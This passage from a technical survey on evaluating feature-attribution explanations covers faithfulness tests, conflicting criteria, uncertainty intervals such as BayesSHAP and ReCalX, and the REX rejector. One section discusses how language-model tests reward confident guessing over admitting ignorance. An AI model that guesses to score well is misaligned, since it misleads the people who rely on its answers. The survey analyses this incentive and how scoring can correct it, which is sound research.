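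Measuring plausibility could not replace the test, because in three models the win rate was almost uncorrelated with how much an explanation's top words overlapped with the words people had marked as important.

The random baseline can expose a decisive-looking map that highlights the wrong words, but it does not detect exaggerated weights. The win rate depends only on which words are in the top 20%, so it would stay the same if the map put nearly all the weight on one of those words.

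### Keeping the same number of words

Comparing two explanations can also be unfair if one leaves more of the input intact. In the Soft-NS and Soft-NC tests, each word is randomly kept or removed, with probabilities set by its attribution score. Soft-NS measures how little the output changes when high-scoring words are more likely to be kept, while Soft-NC measures how much it changes when they are more likely to be removed.

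*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that these tests favor maps with high scores throughout. On film reviews, a map of random scores kept 80 words on average, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. The random map scored 0.132 on Soft-NS, while the six methods scored at most 0.089. Entropy and Gini scores, by contrast, favor concentrated maps.

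Their correction raises every score s, which lies between 0 and 1, to a power α:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here m is the number of words and π is the share the test should keep. They choose α for each map so that every map keeps the same expected share. They then repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

Random scores had the lowest average on the corrected Soft-NS for both Llama and Mistral, but on the corrected Soft-NC they still beat three of the eight other methods on Llama and two on Mistral. In the curves Huang and Chan show for short film reviews, the methods beat random scores only when π was at least about one half. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the model needs more context than a few words provide or because the methods rank the top words badly.

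The correction also removes one way to game the test. If a developer exaggerates by squaring every score, the evaluator can halve α and recover the same map, so the developer gains nothing. Unlike a proper scoring rule, however, the test doesn't penalize the exaggeration.

### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Two reasonable criteria can rank explanations differently even without sampling errors or unnatural inputs. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features whose score is 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions using infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the score lost when only an attribution's top two features remain, and comprehensiveness is the score lost when only those two are missing.

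| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best by one criterion. The one with an infidelity of 0 exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet its top two features produce a score of only 1 out of 20 when the others are absent. This is possible because the features interact, so the effect of removing one depends on which others are present.

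Shanklin and colleagues argue that such criteria test different claims that someone could make with the same explanation, rather than measuring the same quantity with different errors. The explanation's intended use should determine which claim matters.

The main example is the notice US lenders must send stating their principal reasons for denying credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect evenly, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting an error in the applicant's credit use would lower the score by 4, more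 than correcting either listed factor.

For intervention forecasts too, a proper score encourages honesty about the chosen interventions but cannot establish that they were the right ones to choose. Single corrections are an obvious choice if the notice is supposed to help applicants find errors in their records, but they would fail in some cases, such as when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty and correcting just one changes nothing.

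### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common tests of language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Deducting 1 point for a wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and deducting 3 points would raise that threshold to 75%.

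Tests of feature labels can create the same incentive. A labeler that finds no clear pattern makes no prediction and earns no credit, while a firm label will be right about some examples by luck. In a test where half of the examples activate the feature, a proper score could treat "no clear pattern" as a 50% forecast for every example, which gives a Brier loss of 0.25. A label that answers yes or no with full certainty for each example has a loss equal to its error rate, so it must be right more than 75% of the time to do better.

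By this standard, many existing labels should have been withheld. In *Sparse Transformer*, the descriptions of an ordinary model's neurons had an average accuracy of 0.565. Scored as firm yes-or-no forecasts, they would have an average loss of 0.435, much worse than the loss for admitting that there was no clear pattern.

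## Explanations that report their uncertainty or are withheld

A labeler can answer "no clear pattern", but most attribution methods have no such option. They return one score per feature, even if a second run would give different scores. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that some methods for adding uncertainty estimates need correct explanations for calibration, which researchers may not have, especially for images.

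An attribution can be uncertain because the method sampled too few altered inputs, because the model's probabilities are unreliable on those inputs, or because an equally accurate model would have produced a different attribution. Researchers have proposed ways to deal with each problem, but an estimate of one kind of uncertainty provides little information about the others.

### Intervals for sampling noise

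SHAP gave Alice two different lists of reasons for the same loan denial because it relies on random samples. Slack and colleagues measure this noise with Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP:

1. Make altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of features switched off.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the features that remain.
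4. Calculate which other weights would also fit the samples well, and report a range for each feature.

The formula is

$$y = \phi^\top z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right)$$

where z records which features a copy has, φ holds the feature weights, y is the model's output and ε is the error of the linear formula. A copy with a larger π(z) counts for more, so the formula must fit it more closely. LIME and SHAP set π(z) differently. The middle of each range is the weight that the ordinary method would have given for the same samples.

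The width of a range shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the width takes about four times as many samples. Slack and colleagues use this relationship and a first batch of samples to estimate how many more an explanation needs. For images of a handwritten 4, the estimates ran from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest requirement and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones. Using the same number for every image would leave some maps much noisier than others.

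To test the ranges, the researchers calculated 95% intervals from 100 samples and checked how often these contained the weights obtained from 10,000 samples. Across 13 sets of images and records, the intervals contained those weights 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. BayesSHAP had the lowest figure on COMPAS, where its intervals missed about 12% of the time instead of the expected 5%.

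This test checks the intervals against the answer the same method gives with more samples. Good coverage means that the intervals usually contain that answer, which may not be what the model computed.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

Suppose a model outputs 1 if two features are both present or both absent, and 0 if only one is present. The input has both, so removing either one changes the output from 1 to 0. But among the random copies, a feature's presence raises the output when the other feature is present and lowers it when the other is absent. If all copies count equally and the linear formula includes a constant, the best weight for each feature is 0, as are the exact Shapley values. With enough samples, both intervals shrink to a point at 0, and a reader would be very confident that neither feature matters.

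BayesLIME does provide a warning in this case. The linear formula predicts 0.5 for every copy, so it is always wrong by 0.5. Slack and colleagues report the uncertainty of the error term ε separately, and prove that it converges to this misfit while the uncertainty of the weights goes to 0. A chart that shows only the intervals around the weights omits this warning. Slack and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear formula may not capture a highly non-linear model.

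For a method with no randomness, such as Guided Backpropagation, an interval for sampling noise would have no width at all.

Slack and colleagues also asked 31 people to identify handwritten digits after hiding the parts that LIME or BayesLIME ranked highest. For BayesLIME, they used its uncertainty to choose the best explanation for each image. People made errors 30.7% of the time when the parts chosen by BayesLIME were hidden, and 25.7% of the time when those chosen by LIME were hidden. The hidden parts evidently mattered to human readers, but the experiment did not test whether they mattered to the network.

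Narrower 90% intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the right weight 90% of the time. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) introduces EAGLE, which chooses the samples it expects to be most informative, and treats its narrower intervals as an improvement on BayesLIME in their own right. But a method could also narrow its intervals by understating its uncertainty, so Gneiting and Raftery's goal of sharpness subject to calibration applies here too.

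### How Calibrated Explanations builds its intervals

Lofstrom, Lofstrom and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated explanations*, start from the uncertainty of the model's probability instead. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, the method works as Löfström and colleagues describe:

1. Set aside past cases with known outcomes and record the model's score for each.
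2. Add the new case as if its outcome were "no". Fit a curve that never falls as the score rises to the share of "yes" outcomes, and read off the new case's probability. This is the lower bound.
3. Do the same as if the outcome were "yes" to get the upper bound.
4. Combine the two bounds into one estimate:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1 - p_{\text{low}} + p_{\text{high}}}$$

5. Change the value of one feature in several ways, and average the estimates and bounds for the altered cases.
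6. Subtract the altered estimate from the original one to get the feature's weight. Subtract the altered bounds from the original estimate to get the weight's interval.

Suppose an applicant's bounds are 0.79 and 0.84, which combine into 0.80. Changing the applicant's savings gives bounds of 0.55 and 0.68, which combine into 0.60. The weight for savings is then 0.20, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.25.

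This interval treats the original 0.80 as exact. Allowing for the bounds on that figure would widen the interval to between 0.11 and 0.29. More seriously, the guarantee behind the bounds depends on the new case coming from the same population as the past ones. Changing one feature at a time can produce an applicant unlike any in the records, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of employment, and the guarantee does not cover such applicants.

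Löfström and colleagues' faster version alters the past cases in advance instead of altering the new case. This cuts the average time per explanation from 0.220 to 0.002 seconds, but the explanations no longer include the conditions under which a weight applies.

### Correcting overconfidence on altered inputs

A model's probabilities can be reliable on ordinary inputs but unreliable on altered ones. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured this problem and proposed a correction called ReCalX.

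Suppose a network chooses between "kingfisher" and "heron" and scores "kingfisher" 4 points higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. When a grey box covers the beak, the lead falls to 3 points, but the probability is still 0.95, so the beak appears to contribute only 0.03. If the network is right much less than 95% of the time on photographs with this much covered, the small drop reflects overconfidence.

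The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides the scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the network less confident without changing which class it ranks first. ReCalX uses a different T depending on how much of the input is missing:

1. Take 200 labeled examples and make ten altered copies of each for every range, such as 10 to 20% missing.
2. For each range, choose the T that gives the altered copies the best logarithmic score against their true labels.
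3. When explaining a prediction, apply the T for the share of the input that is missing.

If T is 1 for the whole photograph and 3 for the one with the beak covered, the covered photograph's lead falls from 3 points to 1 and its probability falls to 0.73. The beak's contribution then rises from 0.03 to 0.25.

The table gives the largest calibration error at any level of alteration for four of the tests. An error of 0 is perfect. The middle column uses a single T learned from unaltered inputs.

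| Model and data | No correction | Single T | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Simple network, electricity data | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| ResNet for tables, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

ReCalX reduced the error in all four tests, though only slightly on the credit data. The single T increased it in three of them. Calibrating on ordinary inputs is therefore not enough, which is also a reason to be cautious about the intervals in Calibrated Explanations.

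Decker and colleagues then tested whether the explanations improved. They ranked features by Shapley values, removed the top ones, retrained the network and measured how much its loss rose. On the electricity data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the corrected ranking and 24% with the original. The corrected explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly.

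Retraining produces a new network, however, so this test measures how much information the features carry about the right answer, not how much the original network relied on them. The theory behind ReCalX has the same focus. For a set S of features left intact, Decker and colleagues prove that

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S, Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

Here v(S) is how much the features in S improve the network's predictions of the true labels Y. The first term is the bias of the network's predictions when every feature is altered, the second is the information its output carries about the label, and the last is its calibration error. Reducing the calibration error brings v(S) closer to the information the features provide.

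A second theorem limits how far miscalibration can distort a single explanation, but the limit is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence, it allows an average squared error of at least 4.9 per feature, even though the squared error can never exceed 4, because two Shapley values for a probability can differ by at most 2.

The corrected map describes the network together with the correction. Even if the original network is overconfident when the beak is missing, its probability falls by 0.03, so that is the faithful figure for the network itself. The corrected figure of 0.25 may be a better guide to which parts of a photograph identify a kingfisher, but someone auditing the original network should look at both.

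Decker and colleagues show four examples, chosen because correcting for unreliable probabilities changed the maps substantially. The correction made these maps look more decisive, with less noise and more concentration on the main object. In an earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), they judged the correction by whether maps matched human attention and the object's position, which is closer to a test of plausibility.

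### When equally accurate models disagree

Even a noise-free explanation of a well-calibrated model may depend on which model the developer chose. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four models built from decision trees and one logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, on each of 24 datasets. The study compared SHAP attributions only for cases where all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total. In 35.4% of the comparisons, two models' attributions had a rank correlation below 0.5.

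Tree models agreed more with one another (average correlation 0.68) than with logistic regression (0.42). On census income data, the main features in the explanations for XGBoost, a tree model, were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation. For logistic regression, they were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a reason for concern only in the logistic regression explanation.

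Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy and XGBoost 82.7%, so the models were not quite equally accurate. A controlled experiment that Thackshanaramana calls the study's central result is also weaker than it looks. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, but the seed normally has no effect with XGBoost's default settings, so these were probably the same model.

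To flag unstable explanations, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score:

1. Train k models and find the cases on which they make the same prediction.
2. Calculate each model's attribution for the case.
3. Calculate the rank correlation ρ between every pair of attributions and take the average:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \rho\big(\phi_i(x), \phi_j(x)\big)$$

Thackshanaramana advises reporting an explanation if the score R is above 0.7, treating it as tentative if R is between 0.5 and 0.7, and flagging it as uncertain if R is below 0.5. To check these thresholds, Thackshanaramana calculated R from four models and compared the result with the fifth. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when R was above 0.7 and 34.1% when it was below 0.5. But the thresholds came from the same datasets, and Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic with no formal guarantees.

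The result also depends on which models are in the group. With four tree models and one logistic regression, six of the ten pairs contain only tree models. Suppose the tree models rank the features identically, but their ranking has a correlation of 0.3 with the logistic regression's. R is then (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.72, high enough to report the explanation with confidence.

A low R does not mean that any of the explanations is unfaithful. XGBoost may really use marital status while logistic regression uses education. Someone who was turned down for a loan needs to know which features influenced the model that made the decision, even if no other model relies on them. The score is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know which features predict income, because a conclusion that depends on the choice of model is weak.

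*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives each SHAP value an interval and compares these intervals with how much the values vary when the same type of model is retrained on resampled data.

Some evidence suggests that more stable explanations also tend to be more faithful. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts predictions by epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could reduce. When this uncertainty was low, SHAP explanations were more stable, and removing the features they identified changed the prediction much more. But some predictions may have more room to change than others, which could explain part of the second result. Comparing each change with the effect of removing random features from the same input would help rule this out.

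### Withholding poor explanations

If a system can tell which of its explanations are poor, it can decline to show them. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, train a classifier called REX to make this decision:

1. Collect a set of attributions and measure the faithfulness and stability of each.
2. Label each attribution as good or poor, using human judgments where possible.
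3. Train REX to predict the label from the feature scores and the two measurements.
4. Choose a threshold. If REX's score for a new explanation falls below it, withhold both the explanation and the prediction, and pass the case to a person.

In tests on five datasets, an explanation counted as good only if it was outside the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10%, and passed a simulated human judgment of plausibility. REX's AUC for separating good explanations from poor ones ranged from 0.67 on breast cancer data to 0.99 on COMPAS. Prediction confidence was a much worse guide, with an AUC of 0.62 on the breast cancer data and only 0.24 on sleep data, where more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

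The 0.99 was easy to achieve. On COMPAS, the simulated judge called an explanation implausible if it gave any weight to sex or race. REX receives the weights as input, so it only had to learn to check two of them. But if a model does use race to predict reoffending, a faithful explanation will show this, and REX will learn from the judge's rule to withhold it. The prediction is also withheld, which protects the defendant from that decision, but the evidence of the model's flaw is lost unless someone records the rejected explanations.

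The cut-offs for faithfulness are also relative, so the bottom 10% of explanations fail and the other 90% pass, whether the whole set is excellent or bad.

Stradiotti and colleagues also collected real judgments from soccer fans on 1,050 shots. For each shot, the fans saw a model's estimate of the chance of a goal and a SHAP explanation, and rated how well the explanation matched the one they would have given. The researchers removed careless participants and explanations on which people disagreed strongly, which left 718 explanations. REX's AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.46 for the model's confidence and 0.53 for the best alternative. These ratings measure plausibility, so a rejector trained on them alone would tend to withhold explanations that surprise people, including accurate explanations of a model that works in an unusual way.

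With an AUC of 0.64, withholding poor explanations means withholding many good ones too. If REX's scores for good and poor explanations follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects half of the poor explanations also rejects about 31% of the good ones. Suppose a third of 900 explanations are poor. The system would withhold 150 poor explanations and about 184 good ones. Of the 566 it still showed, 150 would be poor, or about 27%, compared with 33% before. With an AUC of 0.94, which REX reached on the census data, a threshold that rejects half of the poor explanations would reject only about 1% of the good ones.

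Each rejection also withholds a prediction that may have been correct and gives a person another case to decide. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold either by how many cases people can handle or by the share of poor explanations in the training data. A less drastic option is to show the prediction and mark its explanation as unreliable. However, readers in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment made little use of explanations of uncertainty once they had seen a certainty score.
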